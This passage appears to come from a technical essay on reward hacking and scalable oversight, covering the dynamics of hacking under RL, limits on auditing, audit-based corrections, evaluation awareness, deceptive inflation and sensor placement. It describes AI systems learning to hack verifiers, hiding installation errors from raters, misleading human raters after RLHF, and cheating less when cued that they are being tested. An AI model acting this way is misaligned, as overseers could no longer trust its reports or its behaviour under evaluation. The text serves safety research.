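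The first term is *correctness-to-hack leakage*. It is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. This could happen if a model is learning to format its answers properly, and the format helps it copy an answer more than it helps it work one out. Leakage can also be negative, in which case it counteracts hacking.

The second term is *hack bias*. Hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so this term is never negative, and it grows with $q$ if the directions stay the same.

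To derive the condition, take the logarithm of the ratio of hacks to correct answers. It changes at the rate $(s_H-s_G)\cdot g$. The direction $g$ equals $p\,[(1-q)s_G+q\,s_H]$, because the accepted answers consist of $G$ and $H$. It also equals $-(1-p)s_N$, because the three probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying the first expression by $1-p$ and the second by $p$, then adding them, gives

$$g=p(1-p)\big[(s_G-s_N)+q(s_H-s_G)\big].$$

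Substituting this into the rate gives the condition, multiplied by $p(1-p)$.

In the simplest case, there is one possible answer of each kind, and each has its own adjustable parameter. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is $2q$, so the hacked share grows if more than half of the accepted answers are hacks and shrinks if fewer are. This happens because training gives more reinforcement to whichever kind the model already produces more often.

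In a language model, all answers share the same parameters, so the threshold can be different. Moya and colleagues simulated this with a small artificial policy that started with a hacked share of 30% and a hack bias of 1.2. They varied the leakage by changing only the features of the rejected answers. Correctness rose throughout when the leakage was −3, rose and then fell when it was −1, and began to fall almost immediately when it was +1. Answers that never earn reward can therefore affect whether training favours hacks.

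The condition describes only the current policy, and it can stop holding as the parameters change. An evaluator also can't check it during ordinary training, because she would have to know which accepted answers are hacks.

### Two assignments, one training record

Moya and colleagues prove three limits on what an evaluator can do with a complete record of training, including every prompt, answer, verdict and version of the parameters.

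An *assignment* is a rule that specifies which answers are correct. It is compatible with the verifier if it counts every rejected answer as wrong. If the same training is run under two compatible assignments with the same random choices, the two records are identical. Both runs start from the same parameters, so they draw the same prompt and produce the same answer. The verifier's verdict doesn't depend on which assignment is true, so both runs make the same update. The same argument applies to every later step.

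A monitor that has only the record can't distinguish an assignment under which every accepted answer is correct from one under which some are hacks, so it must raise its alarm equally often in both cases. If it catches hacking 90% of the time, it also gives a false alarm 90% of the time when there is no hacking.

Knowing that some accepted answers are hacks doesn't show which ones. If a compatible assignment makes some accepted answers correct and others hacks, swapping the two groups gives another compatible assignment that also contains hacks. The monitor's prediction about any accepted answer is right under one assignment and wrong under the other, so its error probabilities under the two assignments add up to 1, and at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

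Moya and colleagues call a change to training *selective* if it makes hacks less likely without making correct answers less likely. Because of the same swap, an evaluator that doesn't know which answers are hacks can't guarantee that a change is selective. A controller that uses only the record makes the same change under both assignments, so if the change lowers the probability of hacks under one, it lowers the probability of correct answers under the other.

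The argument resembles the mirror worlds in the theorem on corrupted rewards and is just as broad, since it allows every compatible assignment, including ones nobody would believe. But the record contains the answers, and a programmer who reads a solution file with a changed target knows that the solution is wrong. Such knowledge rules out many assignments, and Moya and colleagues say that their proofs no longer apply once it rules out either of the two being compared. Many accepted errors therefore come from a superficial check, and reading the answer would expose them. The limits established by the proofs matter more in cases like a report with invented measurements, where reading the answer may not be enough.

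A common safeguard penalizes a policy for moving away from a trusted reference policy. The penalty uses no information about correctness, so it can't guarantee selective control, but it does limit how much the probability of a hack can change. If $K$ is the KL divergence between the two policies, a measure of how far apart they are, that probability differs from the reference policy's by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. With $K=0.02$, the limit is 10 percentage points. This is reassuring if the reference policy hacks 2% of the time, because the new policy can then hack at most 12% of the time. If the reference policy hacks 40% of the time, the new policy still hacks at least 30% of the time.

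### Turning audits into a correction

An audit of an accepted answer rules out every assignment that labels it wrongly. The evaluator can use this information to reduce $p_H$, the probability of a hack, by moving the parameters in the direction $-\nabla p_H$. But this can also make correct answers less likely, because both kinds of answer depend on the same parameters.

The *projected audit correction* removes the part of the push that would change acceptance. Let $P$ be the projection that removes any component along $g$. The parameters then move in the direction

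$$g-\lambda P\,\nabla p_H,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Since the correction leaves the growth of acceptance unchanged, and accepted answers are either correct or hacks, any probability it takes from hacks goes to correct answers. The probability of a hack falls if

$$\lambda\,\lVert P\,\nabla p_H\rVert^2>\nabla p_H\cdot g,$$

which means that the correction outweighs the push towards hacks from the verifier's rewards.

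The theorem needs two main assumptions. *Coverage* requires the audits to include every hack that the policy has any chance of producing during the period in question. *Strength* requires $\lVert P\,\nabla p_H\rVert^2/p$ to stay at or above $\kappa q$ for some fixed $\kappa>0$, so that the correction doesn't fade while hacks remain. If the verifier's pressure on the log ratio of hacks to correct answers never exceeds $D$, the hacked share after time $t$ is at most

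$$e^{-\lambda\kappa t}q(0)+\frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\big(1-e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\big).$$

With $D=1$ and $\lambda\kappa=5$, for example, the limit approaches 5%.

The evaluator doesn't always need to audit every accepted answer. If she audits each one with a known probability, she can scale up the hacks she finds, as she did when she inspected a random 1% of results. The estimated direction is then right on average, though it gets noisier as audits become rarer. This doesn't work if she never audits some kind of answer, or if her audits are systematically wrong.

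The strength assumption is harder to replace. If the model cannot produce fewer hacks without changing acceptance, $P\,\nabla p_H$ is zero and the correction has no immediate effect on hacks.

### Twelve digits, of which the verifier checks two

Moya and colleagues tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. Each prompt gives six digits and a rule that replaces each digit with two digits. If 1 becomes 21 and 2 becomes 12, the input 122112 becomes 211212212112. The verifier checks only the last two digits of the model's answer. Each prompt also contains a hint whose last two digits are right and whose first ten contain at least one error, so copying the hint is a hack that passes the check with a wrong answer.

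The researchers trained the model on examples of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, a common training algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. The table shows results on test prompts, averaged over five runs per method.

| Training | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
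| Verifier only | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

All three methods would have seemed to work about equally well if judged only by acceptance. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took 72 audits per run on average, compared with 293 for auditing all of them.

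The projection mattered less than the audits. Without it, the correction reached 98.4% correct answers with full auditing and 96.1% with a quarter as much, and adding the projection did not raise either figure. But the projected version learned faster. After five rounds of full auditing, it reached 85.0% on a separate set of prompts, compared with 65.6% for the unprojected version.

The experiment shows that the effect isn't limited to idealized training with exact gradients, but it gives little indication of how often such a collapse would happen elsewhere. The researchers had taught the model to copy hints, and every prompt offered one. Nearly every hack was presumably the same trick, so catching a few taught the model something about all the others. The audits were also perfect and took almost no effort, since a program could compare all twelve digits. Hacks in a large software project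 are likely to be more varied, and an auditor may miss some of them.

The decline can be milder in less artificial settings. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and Gangadharan (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained models on weakened versions of an exact checker and measured the results with the exact one. A model trained on one overly lenient version padded its work and ended with a score of 0.940 from that version, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667 on 96 test episodes.

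### How many audits make faking unprofitable

In the accept, reject or inspect game, an inspection was useful because it gave the evaluator information. An audit can also change the system's incentives, and the two purposes require different amounts of auditing.

Suppose the vault camera shows a diamond on 10,000 nights, and the evaluator audits a random 1% of them. If she finds a fake in 30 of those 100 audits, she can estimate that about 30% of the diamonds were fake, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The precision of this estimate depends much more on the number of audits than on the fraction of nights audited.

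For deterrence, the fraction matters. With the earlier payoffs, the system earns 10 for a visible diamond, less 3 for guarding the vault or 1 for pasting up a picture. If the evaluator audits a share $a$ of the nights and gives no reward for a fake she catches, pasting earns on average

$$10(1-a)-1=9-10a.$$

Guarding still earns 7, so faking is the worse choice once the evaluator audits more than 20% of nights. At 1%, faking still earns more, at 8.9, even though she knows how often it happens.

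She can lower the threshold by subtracting a penalty $f$ for each fake she catches. Faking is then no longer worthwhile when $a$ is above $2/(10+f)$, which is 10% for a penalty of 10 and 1% for a penalty of 190. Raising the reward for a visible diamond made no difference without audits, but it now helps because a caught fake forfeits more. With a reward of 100 and no penalty, the threshold is 2%. But if the audits miss half of the fakes, the original threshold doubles from 20% to 40%.

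These thresholds depend on the system's costs, which the evaluator may not know, and on what else the system can do. Suppose it can't guard the vault, so its only alternative to faking is to do nothing and earn 0. Without a penalty, faking is then better for the system than doing nothing if the evaluator audits fewer than 90% of nights.

Li and colleagues found something similar with language models of 3 and 4 billion parameters. In their programming task, an answer that passed the weak check earned 3.5 and a well-formed answer that failed it earned 0.5. They audited a random third of the passing answers and gave each hack they caught −2.5. A hack earned about 1.5 on average, less than a correct answer but more than a well-formed answer that failed the check. By the end of training, between 46% and 56% of answers were hacks, compared with 53% in a run without audits.

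How the training algorithm uses the reward also matters. GRPO reinforces an answer to the extent that it scores above the average for its prompt. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are hacks with a reward of 3.5 and the other 12 are failures with a reward of 0.5. The average reward is 1.25, so each hack is 2.25 above it. If the evaluator catches all four hacks and gives them 0.5, all 16 answers have the same reward, and the model learns nothing from this prompt. If she gives them −2.5, the average falls to −0.25 and each hack is 2.25 below it, so training pushes the model away from hacks as strongly as it would have pushed towards them if she had missed them.

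Auditing every passing answer did not always eliminate hacks when caught hacks carried no penalty. Li and colleagues still found hack rates between 1% and 21% near the end of three runs in which a caught hack earned the same reward as a failure. The hacks disappeared when a caught hack earned −2.5 instead.

Choosing which prompts to audit first also helped. An uncaught hack is reinforced most strongly when few other answers to the same prompt pass, so Li and colleagues started with those prompts, again auditing up to a third of the passing answers. Hacking fell to near zero within about ten steps, and the method needed about half as many audits as random selection because there were soon fewer passing answers to check. With a 10% limit, the method failed, leaving hack rates of 40% and 45% in two runs. A penalty of −11.5 at that limit reduced hacking only temporarily.

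These experiments cover two tasks, with 40 training steps each, and they assume that the stronger check is reliable. If that check can't detect some hacks, the same penalties will push the model towards them.

### Audits that the system can recognize

The evaluator can learn about unaudited nights from audited ones only by assuming that the system behaves the same way on both. Without that assumption, any share of the unaudited nights could be fakes, as with nights that a camera failed to record.

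She can make the assumption much safer by choosing which nights to audit at random after they are over, when the system can no longer react to her choice. If 100 such audits find no fakes, she can be about 95% confident that the overall share of fakes is below 3%. This works as long as the evidence survives until she looks and the system couldn't predict her choice. It helps less before a model's release, when evaluators mostly rely on scenarios they have built themselves, which the model may recognize as artificial.

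The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tests models at this stage. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of episodes in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

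*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes a model's awareness of a test from *evaluation invariance*, which means behaving the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Only invariance is necessary for an audit to be informative. In its own review of the same model, Anthropic judged that treating the situation as a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. But cheema points out that the company gave little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

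*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which models received a task that invited cheating, with or without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line lowered Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but lowered that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. An evaluator who saw only the Fable 5.2 runs with this line would have put its rate of cheating at 7%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it tested a single environment with an unusually obvious cue.

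## Learning goals from raters who see only part

An audit replaces a rater's impression of a case with the true outcome. Without an audit, the evaluator can try to interpret the impression correctly. If a rater prefers one log to another and we know what she thinks happened in each case, we can learn something about her goals from her choice, even when she is wrong about the facts.

### What comparisons reveal

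A *trajectory* is the sequence of states in one episode, and its *return* is the total reward along it, often with later rewards counting for less. In the choice model from the robot hand experiment, a rater prefers a trajectory with return $G_1$ to one with return $G_2$ with probability

$$P(1\succ 2)=\sigma\big(\beta(G_1-G_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The positive number $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better trajectory. If $\beta$ is known, an algorithm can use the formula to calculate how much more she values one trajectory than another from how often she picks it. With $\beta=1$, a rater who picks the first trajectory 73% of the time values it one unit more than the second. By comparing every trajectory with the same reference trajectory, the algorithm can work out all the returns up to an unknown constant added to each. This is enough to find the best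 policy, because adding the same constant to every return doesn't change which policy has the highest average return.

The rewards for single steps are still ambiguous. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that the remaining ambiguity is potential shaping, as in the racing boat example. With a discount factor $\gamma$, potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. Along a trajectory, each state's potential is added when the system arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so only the starting state's potential remains. If all starting states have the same potential, every return shifts by the same amount, and the rater's choices and the best policy stay the same.

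The comparisons also provide no information about the rewards for moves that can't happen in the training environment. This can cause harm only if someone uses the learned reward where those moves are possible.

A rater who never made mistakes would reveal less than one who sometimes did. Her choices would show only the order of the returns, and three trajectories worth 0, 1 and 10 have the same order as three worth 0, 9 and 10. A coin flip between the best and the worst is worth 5 on average, which is better than the middle trajectory in the first case and worse in the second. Mistakes help because the model assumes they become rarer at a known rate as the gap between two returns grows, so their frequency shows the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result depends on this assumption, and real people may not err this way.

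### Separating values from mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an algorithm can't learn both a person's goals and their pattern of mistakes from the same choices without further assumptions. They describe behaviour as the result of a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns rewards into behaviour, including any mistakes. Without restrictions on the planner, any behaviour fits any reward function. Someone who drinks coffee every morning may want coffee and plan well, hate coffee and reliably pick the worst option, or want nothing and drink it out of reflex.

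A preference for simple explanations can count against a realistic account of someone's values and biases. The strange explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be, since each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself, while a realistic account contains more detail.

The choice model avoids this problem by assuming that $\beta$ is positive. If $\beta$ could also be negative, every record of choices would fit two opposite sets of values. Few people would take the negative case seriously, but we can rule it out only because of what we already know about people, since the record fits both cases. The same problem arises in a more plausible form when the rater sees only part of what happened.

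### How good an episode looks

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, change one assumption of the standard model: the rater sees only a sequence of observations, such as a log, instead of the true trajectory. She still cares about the true trajectory, so she forms beliefs about what happened and judges the observations by the return she expects given those beliefs.

Her beliefs make up a matrix $B$ with one row for each possible log and one column for each trajectory. The entry $B(s\mid o)$ is the probability that she gives to trajectory $s$ after seeing log $o$. The table $K$ of sensor probabilities described what each state produces, whereas $B$ describes what the rater infers, rightly or wrongly. If we write the returns as a vector $G$, then the log $o$ looks to her as if it were worth $(BG)(o)$, and she prefers $o$ to $o'$ with probability

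$$\sigma\big(\beta[(BG)(o)-(BG)(o')]\big).$$

Suppose the learning algorithm assumes, as usual, that the rater saw everything. If each trajectory always produces the same log, the algorithm learns to assign a trajectory the value $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$, the apparent value of its log. Training then maximizes the average apparent return, $J_{\text{obs}}$, instead of the average true return, $J$.

The rater can be wrong in two directions. For a single trajectory, the *overestimation error* is the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds $G$, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which $G$ exceeds $G_{\text{obs}}$, or zero. Let $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$ be the averages of these errors under a policy. Lang and colleagues use them to define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy:

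- *Deceptive inflation* means that the overestimation error is higher and so is the apparent return.
- *Overjustification* means that the underestimation error is lower and so is the true return. The rater has a more accurate picture, but at too high a price. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, and leaves no time to plan the next step.

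Their main theorem compares a policy that is best for appearances but not in truth with a policy that is best in truth but not for appearances. Relative to the truly best policy, the other one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof needs one identity, which holds for every policy:

$$\bar E^+-\bar E^-=J_{\text{obs}}-J.$$

The policy that is best for appearances has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, which makes the right-hand side larger. The left-hand side must then be larger too, so $\bar E^+$ is higher or $\bar E^-$ is lower.

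"Deceptive" here does not imply intent. The theorem is also close to trivial accounting, since it shows that some error must shift but not by how much. "Overjustification" covers more than showing off. Suppose the best action is worth 10 but produces the same observation as a disaster worth −100, and the rater thinks the two are equally likely. The best action then looks worth −45 to the rater, so training selects a plainly visible action worth 5 instead. This counts as overjustification, although the system has only avoided an action that the rater could mistake for a disaster.

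### Installing software with the errors hidden

In the main example, a system installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit that needs those drivers. The rater reads only the log. The system can run the CUDA installation normally or add an instruction that discards error messages. A successful installation looks the same in the log either way. If the installation fails and its errors are discarded, the log contains no record of the attempt, so the system appears to have stopped after installing the drivers.

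The table uses a penalty of 1 for hiding a failure. Let $h$ be the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the drivers.

| After the drivers are in place | Log | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system stops | drivers only | 1 | $1-6h$ |
| CUDA installs, with or without hiding | drivers and CUDA | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails and the error is logged | drivers and an error | −4 | −4 |
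| CUDA fails and the error is hidden | drivers only | −5 | $1-6h$ |

Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. Installing normally is then worth $(11-4)/2=3.5$ on average, installing with errors hidden is worth 3, and stopping is worth 1. If $h$ is 0.5, a log that mentions only the drivers looks worth −2 to the rater, so hiding errors looks worth $(11-2)/2=4.5$ on average. The rater values normal installation correctly at 3.5, so training favours hiding errors, which the rater overestimates by 1.5 on average.

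A more suspicious rater would prevent this, because hiding errors looks worth $6-3h$, which falls below 3.5 once $h$ exceeds 5/6. In simulated training runs by Lang and colleagues, the behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted.

Suspicion doesn't always help, though. If the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the best policy is to stop, which is worth 1, while installing normally is worth −2.5. With $h=0.9$, stopping looks worth −4.4, because the rater takes it for a hidden failure. The normal installation then looks best, so training favours an attempt that will probably fail, only because the failure will be visible. This is overjustification, and it lowers the true return by 3.5.

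No other level of suspicion would have led to the best policy here. A hidden failure produces the same log as stopping, and a success produces a much better one, so installing with errors hidden looks better than stopping for every value of $h$.

The rater in these examples is a formula, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). The raters had three to ten minutes to judge a language model's answer. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the models were better at convincing raters but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and about 18 points on programming problems.

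When an answer is either right or wrong, the overestimation error is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted, so this result resembles deceptive inflation. But these raters were short of time, and a more patient reader could probably have found many of the mistakes. Those mistakes aren't identification failures by the test of unlimited time and unlimited observations. The study also used models that are now old and doesn't show how often current models would have the same effect.

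### Correcting for the rater's view

So far the algorithm has relied on the false assumption that the rater saw everything. Suppose we instead give it her exact beliefs and what she saw. Her choices then determine $BG$, the apparent value of every log, up to a constant. We still need to find which returns could have produced these values.

If $G+G'$ would lead to the same choices as $G$, then $BG'$ must have the same value for every log. Each row of $B$ adds up to 1, so we can move this value into the overall constant. This leaves $BG'=0$, so $G'$ lies in the *kernel* of $B$. It raises the returns of some trajectories and lowers others without changing the rater's expected return for any log.

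Returns must also come from rewards for states. Let $\Gamma$ be the map that takes a reward function to its returns by adding up the rewards along each trajectory. Its *image*, $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$, contains all the returns that some reward function could produce. Lang and colleagues prove that the choices determine the returns up to a constant and an element of

$$\ker B\cap\operatorname{im}\Gamma.$$

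They call this set the *ambiguity*. The choices identify the returns, up to the constant, exactly when it contains only zero.

If each trajectory determines its log and at least two trajectories share a log, there are more trajectories than logs, so $B$ has a nonzero kernel. Identification then depends on $\Gamma$, which encodes the assumption that a state has the same reward wherever it occurs.

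In the CUDA example, this assumption isn't enough. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the system would have hidden an error. Suppose the rater thinks these two kinds of success are equally likely. If we add 100 to the reward for success with hiding switched on and subtract 100 from the reward for success with it switched off, her expected reward given the log is still 11, so all her choices stay the same. But an algorithm that inferred these rewards would assign 111 and −89 to the two successes, and would train the system to hide errors.

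A second example doesn't have this ambiguity. A system installs the programming language Python and can then try to install NumPy, a library for it. A normal installation of NumPy logs only errors, so success looks the same as stopping after Python. The system can also choose a verbose installation, which reports success in a long log that the rater would rather not read. Compared with stopping, a successful normal installation is worth 5, a successful verbose installation 4 and a failure −1.

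An algorithm that knows the rater's beliefs can work out these values in three steps:

1. Trying to install NumPy before Python always fails, and the log shows it. By comparing this log with an empty one, the algorithm learns that a failure is worth 1 less than doing nothing.
2. The return for installing Python and then visibly failing to install NumPy is also known from its log. Adding 1 gives the return for installing Python and stopping.
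3. Suppose the rater is 90% sure that a log mentioning only Python means a quiet success. She then values this log at 4.5 more than stopping is really worth. Dividing 4.5 by 0.9 gives 5, the value of a quiet success.

No log unambiguously shows a quiet success, but we can work out its value from other logs because failing has the same value wherever it occurs, and so does stopping.

Timing can help in a similar way. Suppose two hidden states look the same, but a short gap in the log means an 80% chance of the first state, while a longer gap means either is equally likely. If the rater values a short gap at 4 per step and a long one at 2.5, the different probabilities give two equations, which can be solved to show that the first state is worth 5 per step and the second 0.

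Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four versions of the software examples, using a simulated rater and giving the algorithm the rater's exact beliefs. The table shows what the trained system did after installing the drivers or Python.

| Second package | Chance of success | Rater's belief | Ordinary training | Training with the rater's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% sure of a hidden failure | installs with errors hidden | installs with errors hidden |
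| CUDA | 10% | 90% sure of a hidden failure | installs normally | stops (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% sure of a quiet success | stops | installs quietly (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% sure of a quiet success | installs verbosely | installs quietly (best) |

Ordinary training found the best policy in none of the four cases, and the corrected version found it in three. In one of those three, a CUDA case, the ambiguity remains, and the same data would also have supported a bad policy. Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

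Correcting for the rater's beliefs can also make things worse. Suppose two actions worth 1 each look the same to the rater, and a third action, worth 2, looks different. Ordinary training picks the third action. If the rater thinks the first two are equally likely, her choices also fit values of 11 and −9 for them, which also average 1. An algorithm that settled on those values would wrongly pick the first action. The algorithm therefore still needs a sensible rule for choosing among the returns that fit, such as picking the action with the best worst-case return.

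### Where would the beliefs come from?

Nobody can know a rater's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in $B$ causes an error in the inferred returns that is at most proportional to it. The constant of proportionality can be large if the rater's observations barely distinguish the possible returns.

In the NumPy example, suppose the rater thinks there is a 10% chance of a quiet success, so the log looks worth 0.5 more than stopping. If the algorithm assumes the rater's figure is 20%, it infers that a quiet success is worth 2.5 instead of 5. It infers 4 for a verbose success, so training goes back to verbose installations. Any assumed figure above 12.5% has this effect. If the rater's figure is instead 90% and the algorithm assumes 80%, it infers a value of about 5.6 for a quiet success, and the system still learns the best policy.

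The algorithm also can't estimate the beliefs from the same comparisons. An apparent gain of 4.5 could come from a rater who is 90% sure of something worth 5 or from one who is 50% sure of something worth 9. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, with beliefs in place of planning mistakes, and here both explanations are reasonable. The evaluator needs separate evidence about the beliefs. It could ask raters what they think happened, though their answers may differ from person to person and change as they learn more about the system.

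A competent rater might learn what the system tends to do, and Lang and colleagues confirm that a rater who knew the policy and reasoned perfectly would not be misled on average. If she knows that the system always hides CUDA errors, she can infer from a log that mentions only the drivers that the installation failed. With a 50% chance of success, she correctly values this policy at $(11-5)/2=3$. In general, her beliefs, averaged over all the logs a policy produces, match what the policy does.

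But such a rater hardly needs the logs, since she could calculate the policy's average return without them. To know a large neural network's policy this well, she would have to predict its behaviour in situations she can't observe, which are the ones her feedback was supposed to help with. A more realistic rater might find out about the trick only after training has made it common. If she then becomes suspicious enough, training will favour visible errors again, but she will also give lower ratings to systems that had good reason to stop.

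A more serious objection is that real raters don't have beliefs about whole trajectories. Even a short software task has far too many possible trajectories for anyone to assign each a probability. Lang and colleagues accept this and suggest modelling what raters expect about a few features that matter for the reward, such as whether the package works. They also suggest combining many cheap ratings based on partial views with a few expensive ones based on full views, or letting raters question the system about what they missed.

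*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) requires only a model broad enough to cover the rater's beliefs, rather than an exact one, and proposes using large pretrained models to build it. This makes the approach more practical, but a broader model may leave more ambiguity about what the rater values.

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a related problem in which the learning algorithm has to infer the hidden states using an imperfect model of the environment. They separate the error that shrinks as people make more comparisons from the error caused by the imperfect model. More comparisons alone don't remove the second kind, much as the evaluator couldn't learn from more images how often the diamond was in the vault.

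A wrong model introduces a new error at every step, and these errors could pile up. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that they stay bounded if

$$\alpha=(1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi)<1.$$

Here $\kappa_P$ measures how much the possible next states from two different starting states overlap, and $\kappa_\Phi$ measures how much the observations from two different states overlap. Both are worst-case values between 0 and 1. The bound on the accumulated error is $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the bound for a single step, so it is twice as large for $\alpha=0.5$ and ten times as large for $\alpha=0.9$.

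The condition requires the effects of past states to fade quickly. A picture that stays over the vault's lens violates it, because a vault with the picture and a vault without it have no next states in common. That makes $\kappa_P$ zero and $\alpha$ at least 1. Since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, the errors might still stay small, though the theorem does not guarantee this for tampering that lasts.

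## Adding and placing sensors

A scale under the diamond can reveal a picture that stays over the vault camera's lens, but an evaluator with a limited budget has to choose which sensors to add. She can compare possible states in pairs and make sure that whenever two differ in outcome, at least one sensor gives different readings for them.

The table lists five ways of losing the diamond. In the two new ones, a thief swaps it for a glass copy of the same weight or for a lighter copy made of moissanite, a mineral that conducts heat much as diamond does. The evaluator already has the original camera and could add a scale (cost 2), a second camera aimed at the first one's lens (cost 3), or a probe that measures how well the stone conducts heat (cost 5). "Yes" means that the sensor's reading differs from the one it gives when the diamond is in place.

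| What happened to the diamond | Camera | Scale | Lens camera | Heat probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gone, nothing hidden | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Gone, picture over the lens | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Gone, picture over the lens, rock on the scale | no | no | yes | yes |
| Swapped for a glass copy | no | no | no | yes |
| Swapped for a moissanite copy | no | yes | no | no |

Only the heat probe exposes the glass copy, and only the scale exposes the moissanite copy, so she needs both, for a total of 7. Together they also cover the other three rows, so she doesn't need the lens camera and could switch off the original camera.

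If the list has only one good state, she can replace the scale and the probe with a sensor that records whether the vault door opened overnight. It costs only 1, and every theft triggers it. But if a cleaner sometimes comes at night, the list needs a second good state, in which the diamond is in place and the door has opened. The door sensor can't distinguish this state from any of the thefts, so she still needs the scale and the probe. Leaving a good state off the list can therefore mislead her as much as leaving off a bad one.

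*Sensor placement for fault location identification in water networks* (2015) treats the search for failed links in a network in the same way. It shows that the task is equivalent to the *minimum test cover* problem, which is to choose the fewest tests that still separate every pair of items the available tests can separate. The evaluator's task is easier than locating a fault because she only has to separate states that differ in outcome. She doesn't have to tell a glass copy from a moissanite one, for example. With the cleaner included, the vault has seven states and 21 pairs, but only 10 of the pairs differ in outcome.

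In a large system, checking every combination of sensors takes too long. A simple alternative is to keep adding whichever sensor separates the most remaining pairs, but this can select more sensors than necessary. Suppose six pairs remain, and one sensor separates pairs 1, 2, 4 and 5, a second separates 1 to 3, and a third separates 4 to 6. The method picks the first sensor and then still needs both of the others, which would have been enough on their own. But the waste has a limit. For failures in a type of control network, *Failure Detection and Isolation in Integrator Networks* (2014) reports that a method of this kind chooses at most about $\log m$ times as many sensors as necessary, where $m$ is the number of links. For 1,000 links, that factor is about 7.

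### Allowing for false readings

The table covers only the tricks that the evaluator has thought of. To allow for others, she can assume that up to $k$ sensors may show any reading at all, and that she doesn't know which ones. She then needs more than one sensor for each pair of states that differ in outcome:

- To detect that something is wrong, she needs at least $k+1$ sensors that separate the pair. With only $k$ false readings, a bad state can't reproduce all the readings of a good one. The readings then either fit a state with the right outcome or fit no state on the list.
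- To recover the outcome, she needs at least $2k+1$. She looks for a state that would explain the readings with at most $k$ of them false. If two states both pass this test, they differ on at most $2k$ sensors, so $2k+1$ separating sensors rule out such a tie.

For $k=1$, two scales and two heat probes are enough for detection, at a cost of 14. If one scale shows the weight of a diamond and the other the weight of a moissanite copy, she knows that something is wrong but not which scale is right. With three of each, at a cost of 21, she can follow the majority. The same majority argument explains why the rule for reports about rewards required more than $2q$ sources.

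Adding duplicate sensors helps less than these numbers suggest, because $k$ counts sensors rather than tricks, and one trick can fool every duplicate. A bead of lead under the moissanite copy would correct its weight on all three scales, and the copy already passes all three heat probes.

*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) relates such counts to error-correcting codes, which protect messages against transmission errors. The readings correspond to the message, and the number of sensors on which two states differ is their *Hamming distance*. If every two states are at least $d$ apart, one can detect up to $d-1$ false readings and correct any number below $d/2$.

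In their example, two states differ on four of five sensors, and an attacker controls two sensors. Sensor 1 gives the same reading in both states. Sensors 2 and 3 give the readings expected in one state, and sensors 4 and 5 give those expected in the other. The attacker could control either pair, so no one can tell from the readings which state is the true one, even though three of the five sensors are accurate.

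### Sensors on a moving system

Readings taken over time can reveal things that no single reading shows. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, study physical systems that follow linear equations. Leaving out known control inputs, these are

$$x(t+1)=Ax(t),\qquad y(t)=Cx(t)+a(t).$$

The vector $x(t)$ is the state, such as the position and speed of a car, and $y(t)$ contains the sensor readings. The vector $a(t)$ is what an attacker adds to those readings. The attacker can add any values, and vary them in any way over time, but only to a fixed set of at most $k$ sensors.

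Such a system is *observable* if the readings determine the state when there is no attack. It is *$k$-sparse observable* if it stays observable after any $k$ sensors are removed. Shoukry and Tabuada prove that one can recover the state despite $k$ attacked sensors exactly when the system is $2k$-sparse observable.

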